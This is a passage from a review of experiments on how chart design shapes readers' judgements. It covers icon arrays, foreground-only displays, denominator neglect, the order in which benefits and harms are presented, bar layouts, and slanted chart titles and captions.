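The two accounts make the same predictions for every format in the toothpaste experiments, but different ones for an unusual format that draws everyone at risk and gives the victims only as a number. If salience is what matters, this format should make the risk look smaller than any other format does. If proportions matter, it should make the risk look larger than numbers alone do, because it mixes a drawing with a number.

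| Victims | Everyone at risk | Risk should look, if salience matters | Risk should look, if proportions matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Number | Intermediate | Small |
| Picture | Number | Largest | Larger |
| Number | Picture | Smallest | Larger |
| Picture | Picture | Intermediate | Small |

Stone and a different group of colleagues tested these predictions in *Salience Versus Proportional Reasoning* (2018). Their first experiment printed the number at risk in bold and in colour, which should have made the risk look smaller if salience were the cause. This did not change people's risk aversion. The second experiment tested all four combinations in the table. People saw the probability as smaller, and were less risk averse, when both quantities were shown in the same form. Drawing the background also reduced perceived risk somewhat, whichever form the foreground took.

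The results therefore favour proportional reasoning, with a smaller role for salience. The first experiment is weak evidence against salience, because a bold red number may still attract less attention than a picture. The 2003 study also provides some evidence against proportional reasoning. Students who saw stacked bars said they relied less on comparing 30 with 15 than students who saw ordinary bars did, but they did not say they relied more on comparing 30/5,000 with 15/5,000. These reports are not conclusive, because people may take in a proportion from a picture without being aware of comparing anything.

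### Pie charts of road accidents

The section for the victims was far smaller in the stacked bars than in the ordinary bars, so the format changed the size of the shape as well as its context. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Foreground-background salience effect in traffic risk communication*, avoided this by using pie charts, where the slice for the people harmed is the same size whether or not the chart emphasises the rest of the circle. They asked 115 adults at Peking University to choose between two roads to work. One was free but steep, with an accident rate of 7%. The other was a detour that cost 5 yuan a day and had an accident rate of 3.5%.

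People whose pie charts emphasised only the accidents leaned more towards the safer road (average 4.85 on an 11-point scale) than people whose charts emphasised both parts (3.68; p = 0.04, d ≈ 0.39). The slices were identical, so the difference must have come from how the charts showed the background.

Hu and colleagues thought that emphasising only the accidents makes the chart easier to process. In their second experiment, 60 people pressed a button to show which of two pie charts represented the riskier road. Nobody made a mistake, but people answered faster when only the accidents stood out, averaging roughly 480 milliseconds compared with roughly 580 (assuming the published logarithms are to base 10). This does not show that the simpler chart helps people grasp a risk, because the task only required them to find the larger slice, and the rest of the circle is a distraction from that.

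In the third experiment, some of the 76 participants in the analysis were told only to compare the accident rates, while others were told to read the charts carefully and remember the exact rates. In the first group, the averages of 5.53 and 3.79 differed in the usual direction, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The difference between the formats was also not significant in the second group (p = 0.14).

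Hu and colleagues conclude that careful reading reduces the effect. But their test statistics suggest that among careful readers the difference ran in the opposite direction, by about a point and a half. Otherwise, the effect of the format could not have differed significantly between the two groups of readers (p = 0.02). With around 19 people in each condition, the reversal may be chance. It is plausible that careful readers are less affected, and this fits the larger framing bias that Kreiner and Gamliel found under time pressure, but it needs a bigger experiment.

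### Larger probabilities

Nearly all of these studies concerned risks below 10%. Okan, Stone and colleagues (2020), in *Probability size matters*, tested a much wider range. They described a fictitious infectious disease called Slibitis to 1,810 US residents and showed each of them one icon array, with the chance of catching the disease set at 1, 10, 100, 200 or 400 in 1,000. Half of the arrays showed only the people affected, and the other half showed all 1,000. Each array's title gave the total of 1,000, but only the picture showed how many people were affected. The researchers removed the array before asking any questions.

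A second experiment, with 1,931 people, added two vaccines, one that cut the risk by 20% and one that cut it by 80%. In both experiments, "perceived risk" was the average of a rating of the chance (probability perception) and a rating of worry (probability feeling). "Risk aversion" covered protective choices, such as recommending a vaccine, waiting in line for it or paying for it. The table gives Cohen's d, which is positive where the foreground-only array produced the higher score.

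| Chance of disease | Perceived risk, first experiment | Perceived risk, second experiment (80% vaccine) | Risk aversion, first experiment | Risk aversion, second experiment (80% vaccine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 | – | 0.45 | – |
| 0.5% | – | 0.62 | – | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 40% | 0.23 | 0.34 | −0.17 | −0.04 |

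The effect on perceived risk was large for small probabilities and shrank as they grew, but was still present at 40%. The effect on protective choices was smaller and disappeared at 10% in the first experiment and 20% in the second. For the vaccine that cut the risk by only 20%, the format made little difference to choices at any probability, apparently because a small improvement looks small in either kind of picture.

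The effect shrinks because ratings in the part-to-whole group rose more steeply with risk. As the chance of disease rose from 0.1% to 40%, average perceived risk on the seven-point scale rose from 2.03 to 3.94 in that group, but only from 3.36 to 4.27 in the foreground-only group. In the foreground-only group, people who saw one circle rated the risk higher than people who saw ten, 3.36 against 3.00. Without the background, readers could tell that someone was affected but responded only weakly to how many. Part-to-whole displays let readers see that a small risk is small, and there is less to correct when the risk is large.

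### Understanding the size of a risk

A reader can overestimate a risk and still know that one product is twice as safe as another. *Effects of Numerical Versus Foreground-Only Icon Displays on Understanding of Risk Magnitudes* (Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that icons showing only the people harmed raised perceived risk and risk aversion. The icons also reduced people's understanding of absolute risk, but did not affect their understanding of relative risk. This makes sense because readers can compare 30 people harmed with 15 without seeing everyone at risk, but they need that total to tell that the risks are 0.6% and 0.3%.

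Okan and colleagues found the same split in their second experiment. They asked people how many in 1,000 would catch the disease with no vaccine and with each of the two vaccines, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 25% of the true number. People who saw foreground-only arrays got an average of 1.58 of the three answers right, compared with 1.82 for people who saw part-to-whole arrays. The disadvantage did not vary significantly with the size of the probability, so the researchers conclude that it applies to large risks as well as small ones. At 10%, however, the two groups scored almost identically, 1.40 and 1.41. The format did not significantly affect how well people understood relative risk.

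In the first experiment, foreground-only arrays appeared to improve understanding at 10% and 20% only because of the answer options. People chose from five ranges, and the highest was correct for every chance of 10% or more, so anyone who overestimated these risks still got the answer right.

People also liked the foreground-only arrays less in both experiments. For large probabilities, a foreground-only display reduces understanding somewhat without making people noticeably more cautious. For small probabilities, it does make people more cautious, but Okan and colleagues regard its use as ethically questionable if it leaves people less informed. They report that in earlier work on bar graphs, printing the number harmed and the number at risk above each bar removed the loss of understanding. This has not been tested with icon arrays.

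Some tests of understanding cannot detect the loss. Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, showed 407 adults the risk of stroke and death after three treatments for a blocked neck artery. About 61% of those who saw icon arrays and 59% of those who saw bar graphs answered all three questions correctly. But participants only had to identify which treatment had the highest or lowest risk, which they could do without knowing how large any of the risks was.

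### Grades for icon arrays and foreground-only displays

In the Making Numbers Meaningful review, Ancker and colleagues grade several of these comparisons for single probabilities. "Feelings" in the table means probability feelings.

| Comparison | Conclusion | Evidence | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground-only or part-to-whole graphic | Chance seems larger with the foreground-only graphic; results for feelings are inconsistent | Strong | 10 |
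| Foreground-only icons or a number | Chance seems larger with the icons | Strong | 4 |
| Foreground-only icons or a number | Feelings do not differ | Strong | 3 |
| Part-to-whole icon array or a number | Chance seems smaller with the array; too little evidence on feelings | Strong | 12 |
| Part-to-whole icon array added to a rate such as 4 in 100 | No change in perceptions or feelings | Strong | 10 |
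| Icon array or bar chart | Chance seems larger with the bar chart | Moderate | 2 |
| Abstract or human-shaped icons | No difference in perceptions; feelings not tested | Strong | 3 |
| Random or grouped icons | No difference in perceptions or feelings | Moderate | 8 |

As in the toothpaste experiments, a given chance seems largest when the graphic shows only the victims, smaller when it is given as a number, and smallest in a part-to-whole array. The individual findings vary more than the grades suggest. In comparisons of part-to-whole arrays with numbers, for example, five findings show that the array lowers perceived probability and five show no difference.

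The rows on icon arrays and numbers also suggest that an array changes readers' impressions when it replaces a number, but usually not when it accompanies one. A reader who sees "4 in 100" in print may rely on that number and treat the picture as an illustration.

The effect of these displays on what people do is much less certain. Ancker and colleagues found moderate or strong evidence of an effect on health behaviour or intentions for only three of the formats they reviewed: the 1-in-X format, anecdotes, and positive or negative wording. Foreground-only graphics are not among them, which fits the modest effects on protective choices that Okan and colleagues found.

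### Denominator neglect

People can also neglect the number at risk when a chance is presented only in numbers. Psychologists call this denominator neglect, which means paying too much attention to how often something happened and too little to how often it could have happened. In an experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997), people rated cancer as riskier when it was described as killing 1,286 people out of 10,000 (about 13%) than as killing 24.14 out of 100 (about 24%).

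The same error can distort judgements of a treatment. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) describes a survey of 1,047 adults in the United States and Germany about an imaginary heart drug. In one version, 80 of 800 patients without the drug died of a heart attack, compared with 5 of 100 patients who took it. The drug halves the risk, from 10% to 5%, but someone who compares only the numbers of deaths, 80 and 5, would conclude that it prevents about 94% of deaths.

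Among people with low numeracy, 71% overestimated the benefit in this version, compared with 25% of people with high numeracy. When the treated group was larger, with 40 deaths among 800 treated patients and 10 among 100 untreated ones, 67% of people with low numeracy underestimated the benefit. When the groups differed in size, adding icon arrays for both groups reduced the share of wrong answers from 74% to 42% among people with low numeracy and from 26% to 15% among people with high numeracy.

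These results concern comparisons between groups of different sizes, where looking only at the deaths gives a wrong answer. Evidence on single probabilities is more mixed. Ancker and colleagues report five credible findings on whether the same chance seems larger when the denominator is bigger, and four showed no difference. Denominator neglect is therefore a risk in some tasks, but it is less clear that readers do it in general.

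### The 1-in-X effect

The review found that "1 in 10" seems a bigger chance than "10 in 100", which is known as the 1-in-X effect. Denominator neglect, or paying too much attention to the numerator, cannot explain this because it would make "10 in 100" seem bigger. The two effects are therefore not a single bias about ratios.

Even within one set of five experiments by Sirota and colleagues, the effect appeared in only two. The exact wording may also matter, since "1:X" seemed larger than "one in every X" in one finding, but Ancker and colleagues consider a single finding too little to support a conclusion.

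The reviewers found moderate evidence that adding an icon array of the whole group to a 1-in-X figure, such as one coloured icon among 12, makes the chance seem smaller. In one experiment, the array also narrowed the gap between 1-in-X figures and rates per 100 or 1,000. A chart caption giving "1 in 12" may lead readers to a higher estimate, and a part-to-whole graphic beside it may partly offset this.

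### The shape and arrangement of icons

Designers who draw everyone at risk still have to decide what the icons look like and where to put the coloured ones. The reviewers rate the evidence as strong that abstract blocks and human figures produce the same perceived probability, but they base this on only three findings. *Investigating Perceptual Biases in Icon Arrays* (Xiong, Sarvghad and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which more lifelike icons were associated with higher perceived risk, so the question may not be settled.

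Xiong and colleagues found larger differences between arrangements than the review suggests. They showed 49 undergraduates grids of 100 squares for one second each and asked what percentage was filled. Estimates were most accurate when the filled squares started from the top, ran in alternate rows or filled the grid diagonally. Students overestimated the percentage when the filled squares clustered in the centre and underestimated it when they lined the edge. When the filled squares were scattered at random, students overestimated some percentages and underestimated others.

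In *Effects of icon arrays to communicate risk in a repeated risky decision-making task* (2022), Price, Carlock and colleagues showed 218 students arrays of red and blue "jelly beans" for 1.2 seconds. Students who saw the red icons scattered estimated a higher percentage than those who saw them grouped, and the gap widened as the true figure rose from 5% to 25%.

Exposure time probably explains much of the conflict with the review. A reader with only a second has to judge by area or density, and the arrangement affects both. With more time, or with a printed number, the reader doesn't need to estimate. Grouping the icons from one end is the safer choice, since it was among the most accurate arrangements at a glance and there is no evidence that it harms readers who have more time.

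### Icon arrays for a vaccine side effect

Most of these experiments use invented diseases and products, but *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022) used a real vaccine risk. On 13 April 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paused use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six reports of a serious clotting condition among about 6.8 million doses. Two days later, the researchers began testing whether a picture of the risk would have limited the alarm.

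The researchers analysed the answers of 1,052 online participants. Each person read a short announcement that gave the risk as 6 people, 6 in 6.8 million people or 0.0001% of people. About half then scrolled through an array of one million dots, one of them red. Participants used sliders to report whether the announcement had made them more hesitant, more worried about safety and less likely to recommend the vaccine. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (no increase in aversion) to 1 (a large increase).

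The average was 0.66 without the array and 0.53 with it, an effect size (d) of about 0.4. The benefit was similar for all three wordings, so the array did more than supply a missing denominator. A second experiment with 851 people replicated the result, with averages of 0.63 without an array and 0.52 with one. Adding 10,000 green dots to show the lives that vaccination would save among a million people produced an average of 0.50, about the same as the plain array. The evidence that the arrays also reduced aversion to COVID-19 vaccines in general was weaker.

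This appears to conflict with the review's conclusion that adding an icon array to a rate makes no difference. The reason may be that one in a million is far smaller than the chances in most earlier studies and much harder to imagine. Fansher and colleagues suggest that the red dot may not have mattered and that scrolling through the dots taught people how large a million is. Only people who saw the array also read a paragraph explaining that just one of the dots represented someone who would have the side effect, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the explanation. The experiments measured the attitudes people reported immediately after reading, so it is unknown whether more of them went on to get vaccinated.

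### Icon arrays in a game of chance

Price and colleagues tested whether icon arrays improve decisions when people have something to gain or lose. In their computer game, players could try to defuse a bomb or pass. They gained 10 points if they succeeded and lost more than that if the bomb exploded, with the size of the loss varying from trial to trial. The chance of an explosion was between 5% and 25%. At a 10% chance, for example, the gamble breaks even when the loss is 90 points, because a 90% chance of winning 10 points balances a 10% chance of losing 90. It is worth taking if the loss is 40 points, but not if the loss is 140.

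In the first experiment, 88 students played 75 rounds each. One group saw the chances of an explosion and of no explosion as percentages. The other saw an array of 100 squares with the explosions scattered at random. Scores averaged 7 points with percentages and −11 with arrays, a trivial difference given that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 150. A second experiment, with 113 students, added an array with grouped icons, and again the scores did not differ significantly. People with low numeracy did no better with the arrays either.

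The raw scores depended partly on luck, so Price and colleagues also calculated how many points each player's choices would earn on average. In the first experiment this was 21 points with percentages and 23 with arrays, far below the 125 a player could expect from taking every good gamble and refusing every bad one. A player who took every gamble would expect zero. The task may have been too hard for a better picture of the probability to help, since players also had to weigh the probability against the loss.

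In the second experiment, however, students who saw scattered icons took fewer risks than students who saw percentages or grouped icons, especially when the chance of an explosion was high. They took fewer good gambles as well as fewer bad ones, so the format made them more cautious but no better at choosing. This caution matches the higher percentages that other students estimated for scattered icons.

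These experiments did not test omitting the background, because even the percentage group saw both the chance of an explosion and the chance of none. They were also too small to rule out a modest benefit. The first could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more in points earned. Price and colleagues add that icon arrays might help more with chances below 1%, which people find harder to imagine and which the game did not include. The vaccine experiments, where an array did make a difference, involved a chance below 1%.

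## The order and arrangement of the information

A chart that shows both outcomes and everyone at risk still puts its information in some order. A patient may read about a drug's benefits before its side effects, see one chart just before another, or see two bars side by side that another layout would separate. Experiments on the first kind of order measured how common and how worrying people thought a harm was. Most experiments on the other two measured how people saw a pattern or which comparisons they made, so they are only indirect evidence about judgements of probability or severity. In the main exception, people predicted the winner of a contest from a chart.

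### Benefits before or after harms

The main evidence on the order of messages comes from a randomized trial about tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the chance of a first breast cancer but has side effects. In *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010) gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer a decision aid, a guide that sets out the options and their likely results. The conference abstract *Decision Aid Design Decisions Had Significant Impact on Patients' Knowledge, Risk Perceptions* (Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues, 2006) gives more detail on what appears to be the same trial. The women were aged 40 to 74 and had at least a 1.66% chance of developing breast cancer within five years.

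The researchers varied five features of the aid at once so that they could test each on the whole sample. They changed whether the risks came before or after the benefits, whether the aid used pictographs to show the figures, and whether the figures were out of 100 or out of 1,000. They also changed whether the aid gave each risk as a total or as the increase due to tamoxifen, and whether it included the risks of other serious diseases.

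Ubel and colleagues found that women who read about a drug's benefits first worried more about its side effects and thought them more common than women who read about the side effects first (p < 0.02). Stating total risks instead of the increase in risk had a similar effect. Women who read about the benefits first also thought less favourably of the drug.

The order effect disappeared among women who also read about competing health risks, such as colon cancer and heart attack. These figures may have given readers a standard for judging the side effects, so that they relied less on whatever they had read last, but the trial did not test this explanation. The comparison may have missed a small remaining effect. If the researchers divided the women evenly, only about 165 of those who saw the competing risks read the material in each order, and groups of that size would miss a true effect of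 0.2 more than half the time. Fagerlin and colleagues say only that the order effects were reduced for several measures. A drawback of the extra figures is that they made women less interested in learning more about tamoxifen (p = 0.01).

Ancker and colleagues rate the result as highly credible but the evidence on order as weak, because the tamoxifen trial is the only study they describe of how order affects perceptions and feelings.

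An earlier experiment suggests that order matters less when the risks are serious. Bergus and Levin (2002), in *Presenting risks and benefits to patients*, gave 685 people in doctors' waiting rooms a brochure about one of three treatments for narrowed arteries in the neck. The treatments were aspirin, which has low risks and low benefits, an operation with high risks and high benefits, and another with high risks and unknown benefits. Half of the brochures for each treatment described the risks first. People rated the treatment from 0 to 100 and said whether they would consent to it.

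Aspirin's rating fell by 10.9 points among people who read about the risks last, compared with 5.2 points among those who read about them first (p = 0.02). People who read about the risks last were also less likely to consent, with an odds ratio of 2.27 (p = 0.04). Order made no detectable difference for either operation. Where order mattered, people said the risks had influenced their decision less. Perhaps a serious risk determines the decision wherever it appears, so order has more effect when the risk is slight. The ratings measure attitudes to a treatment, not how likely or worrying its risks seemed.

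### Primacy, recency and anchoring

In both medical studies, people gave more weight to what they read last, which psychologists call a recency effect. In a primacy effect, the earliest information has the most influence. Some framing bias remained when a sentence named both a driving instructor's passes and failures. This was a primacy effect, because people leaned towards whichever outcome came first.

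These two terms describe whether the start or end of a sequence has more influence, and the causes can differ. One cause is memory, since people recall the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle, a U-shaped pattern that *Evaluating Information Quality of Revised Patient Education Information on Colonoscopy* traces to an early paper by Murdock. Someone who answers questions right after reading a long decision aid may remember the last part best. Memory matters less for a single sentence, but early information can also change how people interpret what follows. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes how first information can narrow attention and produce tunnel vision.

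There is no general rule about whether the first or last item has more influence. *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians*, which reviews research on decision-making, treats primacy as the common pattern and recency as the less prominent one. The tamoxifen and aspirin results show recency instead, so a designer can't assume that the first panel of a chart will have the most influence.

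Anchoring is a more specific process in which people rely too heavily on a starting value. Tversky and Kahneman showed it in 1974 by spinning a rigged wheel of fortune and then asking people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The anchor need not be evidence, since everyone could see that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. Anchoring on an early figure can produce a primacy effect, but it can't explain a recency effect.

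Priming is a separate effect that, according to *In Automation We Trust* (2020), occurs when something a person has just perceived influences a later decision. An earlier chart could act as an anchor by supplying a reference value, or as a prime by making some feature of the next chart easier to see.

### One chart after another

Calero Valdez, Ziefle and Sedlmair (2017), in *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization*, tested for both effects in five studies with scatterplots. Each plot contained two classes of dots, and people judged how clearly the classes separated. The researchers found that people judged the same plot differently depending on which plots they had seen before, but only "under certain circumstances". *A Survey of Perception-Based Visualization Studies by Task* (2021) reports that priming is more frequent than anchoring in this kind of judgement.

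Participants in these studies judged how scatterplots looked, not how large a risk was. It is reasonable to suspect that a chart of a common disease makes the next chart, of a rarer one, look reassuring, but these studies support that only indirectly.

Wesslen (2019) studied a task closer to an everyday decision. In a laboratory experiment, 94 people used a system of linked charts to identify Twitter news accounts that spread misinformation. The researchers varied the advice on strategy and used different versions of an introductory video to create different visual anchors. These changes affected how people used the system, how fast they worked, how confident they were and, under some conditions, how accurate they were. The experiment tested decisions about which accounts to distrust, which goes beyond what readers notice, but it didn't measure how likely or serious a stated risk seems.

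An article can also prepare readers for a chart. In *Multimodal Data Comprehension*, Wang, Sun and Szafir (2026) used 12 charts from *The New York Times*, each with two or three paragraphs of its story. Sixty people online each saw four charts, two before the text and two after it. They described their understanding of the data after seeing the first part, whether chart or text, and again after the second. Eight more people did the task in person while thinking aloud.

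People who saw the chart first described a range of patterns, and 67 of 120 answers included guesses about causes. They then used the text to check their guesses, and sometimes corrected themselves. One reader of a chart about farming in Kansas had linked falling groundwater to corn yields, then realised from the text that the yields reflected a switch to farming without irrigation.

People who read the text first usually treated the chart as confirmation. About 60% kept the same main claim after seeing it, the other 40% added detail from the chart, and nobody challenged the text. All ten people who started with the text about shorter baseball games wrote about the rule changes both before and after seeing the chart.

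Readers mentioned secondary patterns that were not in the text, such as outliers, 69 times when the chart came first and 22 times when the text came first. Wang and colleagues describe these as counts of participants, but 69 is more than the total number of people in both parts of the study, so they are probably counts of answers. The experiment recorded only what readers wrote down, so some who had already summarised the article may have seen other patterns without thinking them worth adding.

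### Bars within a chart

The layout of a single chart influences which comparisons readers make. Suppose a bar chart shows the risk of a disease for smokers and non-smokers, before and after treatment. Grouping the four bars by smoking status makes the effect of treatment easier to see, while grouping the same bars by time makes the effect of smoking easier to see.

In *Visual Arrangements of Bar Charts Influence Comparisons in Viewer Takeaways*, Xiong, Setlur and colleagues (2021) tested four layouts for two groups of bars: one group above the other, the groups side by side, matching bars next to each other on a shared axis, and stacked bars. They expected people to compare bars that were close together or lined up. They asked people to type the main patterns they saw, then sorted the answers by the comparison each one made. People made different comparisons depending on the layout. The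 researchers also asked experts in chart design which layout they would choose for each comparison, and the experts' choices only partly matched what readers had done.

The method depends on interpreting people's sentences, which are often ambiguous. "East makes more revenue from Company A and B" could mean that the East branches earn more in total or that they earn more at each company. Xiong and colleagues therefore also asked people to mark the parts of the chart they had compared. Their pilot studies had shown that people struggled to break their comparisons into more formal parts.

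The position of a value can also affect how accurately people read it. In *Anchoring and Alignment*, Bailey and Gleicher (2025) found that people estimated the size of a segment in a pie chart or stacked bar more accurately when it started or ended at a marker. People also did better when the segment had a recognisable size, which Bailey and Gleicher call an anchor value. This term is unrelated to anchoring on an earlier number.

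These two studies show that layout affects what readers compare and how precisely they read it, much as scattered and grouped icons led to different estimates at a glance. Neither measured whether a result seemed likely, worrying or serious to readers. The most direct evidence on whether changing the comparison also changes the judgement comes from a study of predictions.

### Predicting the leader or the challenger

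In *Same Data, Diverging Perspectives*, Bearfield, van Weelden and colleagues showed people three years of results from an invented student election and asked who would win in Year 4.

| Year | Blue party | Green party | Blue's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 32.5% | 14.5 points |
| 2 | 44% | 38% | 6 points |
| 3 | 51% | 47% | 4 points |

Blue has won every year, but green's share has grown each year. A straight line fitted to each party's results puts green at about 54% in Year 4 and blue at about 51%. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so the trends can't both continue unchanged, but they show that it is reasonable to back either party.

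In the first experiment, 125 people saw the results, the same six numbers, as either a bar chart or a table. They chose a winner, rated how likely that outcome was, and then picked the pattern that best matched their reasoning. Those who saw the bars split about evenly between the parties, while those who saw the table more often chose blue (p = 0.014). The format therefore changed a judgement of probability. Bearfield and colleagues suggest that readers can see green's rise as a single slope in the bars, whereas with a table they have to do arithmetic.

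Nearly everyone who backed blue cited a pattern that favoured blue, and nearly everyone who backed green cited one that favoured green. People may have based their prediction on the pattern they noticed, or they may have chosen a winner first and then looked for a justification. The researchers therefore ran the bar chart again with 141 people who had to name the pattern that stood out before predicting the winner. This time 62% picked a pattern favouring green. Of these, 67% predicted a green win, while 70% of those who picked a pattern favouring blue predicted a blue win. The link was much weaker, with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, falling from 1 to 0.36. Much of the original agreement was probably justification after the fact, although a substantial link remained.

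In a further experiment, 271 people saw both the bar chart and a line chart of two companies' market shares, in random order. They tended to back the leader in both or the challenger in both, but the correlation was only 0.21. Bearfield and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some people habitually look for leads and others for trends. They acknowledge that the first chart may instead have primed people to look for the same pattern in the second.

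The last experiment, with 376 people, is the best test of cause because the researchers randomly assigned the emphasis. Each person saw the election bars with one party's pattern emphasised by one of three methods. The table shows how much the choice of party changed predictions, with the first experiment for comparison.

| What differed between the charts | Cramér's V | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart or table | 0.22 | 0.014 |
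| Marks drawn around blue's wins, or a trend line along green's rise | 0.43 | below 0.001 |
| Green bars faded, or blue bars faded | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Blue bars in red and green bars in grey, or the reverse | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Drawing on the chart changed predictions considerably, with a V of 0.43, or a gap of roughly 40 percentage points between the two groups in how often they chose blue. Fading or recolouring the bars had no detectable effect, even though a computer model of visual attention predicted that the emphasised bars would stand out. With about 125 people per method, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a true V of 0.11, so a modest effect of colour is still possible.

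The contrast suggests that showing readers how to interpret the bars influences them more than drawing attention to some bars. A trend line highlights a comparison across years and encourages readers to extend it into Year 4, but a bright colour does not. The annotated charts are therefore closer to emphasis framing than the bar chart and the table are, because those two only present the same results in different forms.

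The election was deliberately neutral, and nobody judged how serious an outcome would be. When people care about a subject, their beliefs may also affect where they look. Bearfield and colleagues cite a study of a global temperature chart in which people who believed in climate change looked more at the rising sections of the line, while those who didn't believe in it looked more at the flat sections.

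## The words on and around a chart: titles, captions and labels

Drawing a trend line over the election bars changed which party readers expected to win. Designers more often guide readers with words, such as a title, a caption or a label on the chart. *Visualization Rhetoric* (Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2011) compared narrative charts with framing in political messages. Experiments on slanted chart titles followed later in the decade.

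### How a title can steer a reader

In *Frames and Slants in Titles of Visualizations on Controversial Topics*, Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2018) collected 888 titles that 111 US adults wrote for two charts. Each chart could support either side of a policy argument. One compared how many Syrian refugees various countries had accepted, and the United States ranked third by number but last as a share of population. The other showed the US defence budget over several decades, which had drifted upwards in constant dollars while falling as a share of GDP.

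Some of the titles only point to part of the data, such as "Comparison of defense budget to GDP". Others state a conclusion, such as "US falls short in comparison to other countries", and others set a mood, such as "Letting in potential killers?" and "Syrians need homes too". Neither of these last two contains a fact from the chart.

A plain title can still favour one side, for example by mentioning only the share of GDP, which draws readers to the falling line. Kong and colleagues suspect that such titles are the most dangerous because they look neutral. People also slant titles without meaning to. When the researchers asked for a neutral title, about 30% of the titles people wrote still favoured one side. Among the writers who had an opinion on the issue, 26 slanted the title towards their own side and 18 against it, a difference that could easily be chance.

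Readers rely heavily on titles. In an eye-tracking study by Borkin and others, cited by Kong and colleagues, people spent more time on a chart's text, especially the title, than on anything else. Chart-design guidelines from the University of Vienna report interviews in which titles and subtitles strongly influenced how lay people interpreted charts. Unclear titles confused them, and sensational ones sometimes struck them as emotionally manipulative.

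### Accurate but one-sided titles

In a second experiment, Kong and colleagues showed the two charts to 104 people who matched the US population on age, gender, income, education and ethnicity. Every title was accurate but covered only one of the chart's two measures. One refugee title named four countries that had accepted a higher percentage than the United States, while the other named four countries whose combined total was lower than the American one. Everyone who had an opinion saw one title that agreed with it and one that disagreed.

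People looked at each chart for at least 30 seconds and answered factual questions about details that the title left out. They then wrote down the chart's main message with the chart hidden. The table shows how many messages supported or opposed the policy in question, which was either admitting more refugees or raising the defence budget.

| Title seen | Message supports the policy | Message opposes the policy | Neutral message |
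|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the policy | 52 (46%) | 13 (12%) | 48 (42%) |
| Opposes the policy | 11 (13%) | 25 (29%) | 49 (58%) |

Of the 101 messages that took a side, 77 agreed with the title (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that the title affects what people remember as the point of a chart. It is weaker evidence that they misread the data, because a title usually gives the main message and people may have repeated it. The experiment also had no group with a neutral title, so it can't show how far each title moved readers from the message they would have chosen on their own.

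Few participants noticed that the titles were slanted. About 80% called the information neutral, whether or not the title agreed with their opinion. Forty-four of the 104 people in the study explained at least one of these answers by saying that the chart only presented statistics. A third of participants could not remember either title, although many of them had already written down what a title said as the chart's main message.

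The titles did not detectably change readers' opinions of the policies (p = 0.46 for the difference between supporting and opposing titles). Kong and colleagues had expected this, since a single chart rarely changes a firm political view. A title may have more influence when readers have not thought about the topic before.

### Titles that do not match the chart

A year later, Kong, Liu and Karahalios (2019), in *Trust and Recall of Information across Varying Degrees of Title-Visualization Misalignment*, tested whether readers would notice a bigger mismatch. They used the same two charts and nearly the same procedure with 200 new participants. Half saw charts that emphasised one measure in a dark, solid colour and faded the other, with a title about the faded measure. The other half saw charts that left out the title's measure. For example, the title might describe a rising budget in constant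 dollars above a chart that showed only the budget's falling share of GDP.

| | Title's measure faded | Title's measure missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled only the general topic | 53% | 47% |
| Recalled the title's message | 34% | 32% |
| Recalled the chart's message | 14% | 21% |
| Called the information on the defence budget biased | 13% | 28% |
| Thought the title appropriate | 79% | 60% |

Readers recalled the title's message more often than the chart's, even when nothing in the chart supported it. The share of answers reflecting the title was about half the 65% found in the 2018 experiment. A clear mismatch seems to weaken the title's influence without removing it, although the two experiments used different samples.

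The title had much more effect on the refugee chart than on the defence chart. When the refugee title was about the low American percentage, 33% of answers mentioned that the United States had taken few refugees. When it was about the high American total, 19% mentioned that the country had taken more than others. On the defence chart, about 23% of answers mentioned a falling budget after a title about the fall. After a title about a rise, 20% still mentioned a fall and 12% mentioned an increase. Kong and colleagues suggest that people can see a falling line at a glance, whereas checking the refugee title meant adding up the bars of several countries.

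Between 72% and 87% of people called the information neutral, depending on the chart and the condition. Kong and colleagues treat this as a failure to notice bias, but titles about a measure missing from the chart did not strictly contradict the chart. A budget can rise in dollars while it falls as a share of GDP, so a reader could trust both the title and the chart without making a logical error. Readers rated the title about 0.7 points less credible on a seven-point scale when its measure was missing. Their ratings of the data and the chart also fell, but by less.

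Both experiments tested memory within minutes. In *Effects of title wording on memory of trends in line graphs*, people did a demanding task before recalling a graph. The strength of the title's wording changed the trend they remembered in some experiments but not others.

### Captions and annotations

Captions seem to work in a similar way. *The Role of Text in Visualizations* (Stokes, Bearfield and Hearst, 2024) describes research on line charts by Kim, Setlur and Agrawala, in which readers were more likely to mention a feature in their own summary when the caption described it. But when the caption described a minor feature, readers still gave a more visually prominent one as their takeaway, according to *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023).

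Stokes and colleagues asked whether text also changes what readers expect to happen next. They used ambiguous charts like those of Bearfield and colleagues, in which Blue had led every year but Green was catching up. Half of the participants saw bar charts and half saw line charts. All of them predicted which side would win and judged which side the chart's author favoured.

In the first study, with 640 people, the text was either a title or an annotation next to the data. A control group saw only a neutral title, such as "Student Government Election Voting Results". For everyone else, the text favoured one side in one of three ways:

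- a comparison of values, such as "Votes for Blue greater than Green in Years 1, 2, and 3"
- a description of the pattern, such as "Year after year, Blue has received more votes"
- outside information, such as "Blue group students highly involved in clubs on campus"

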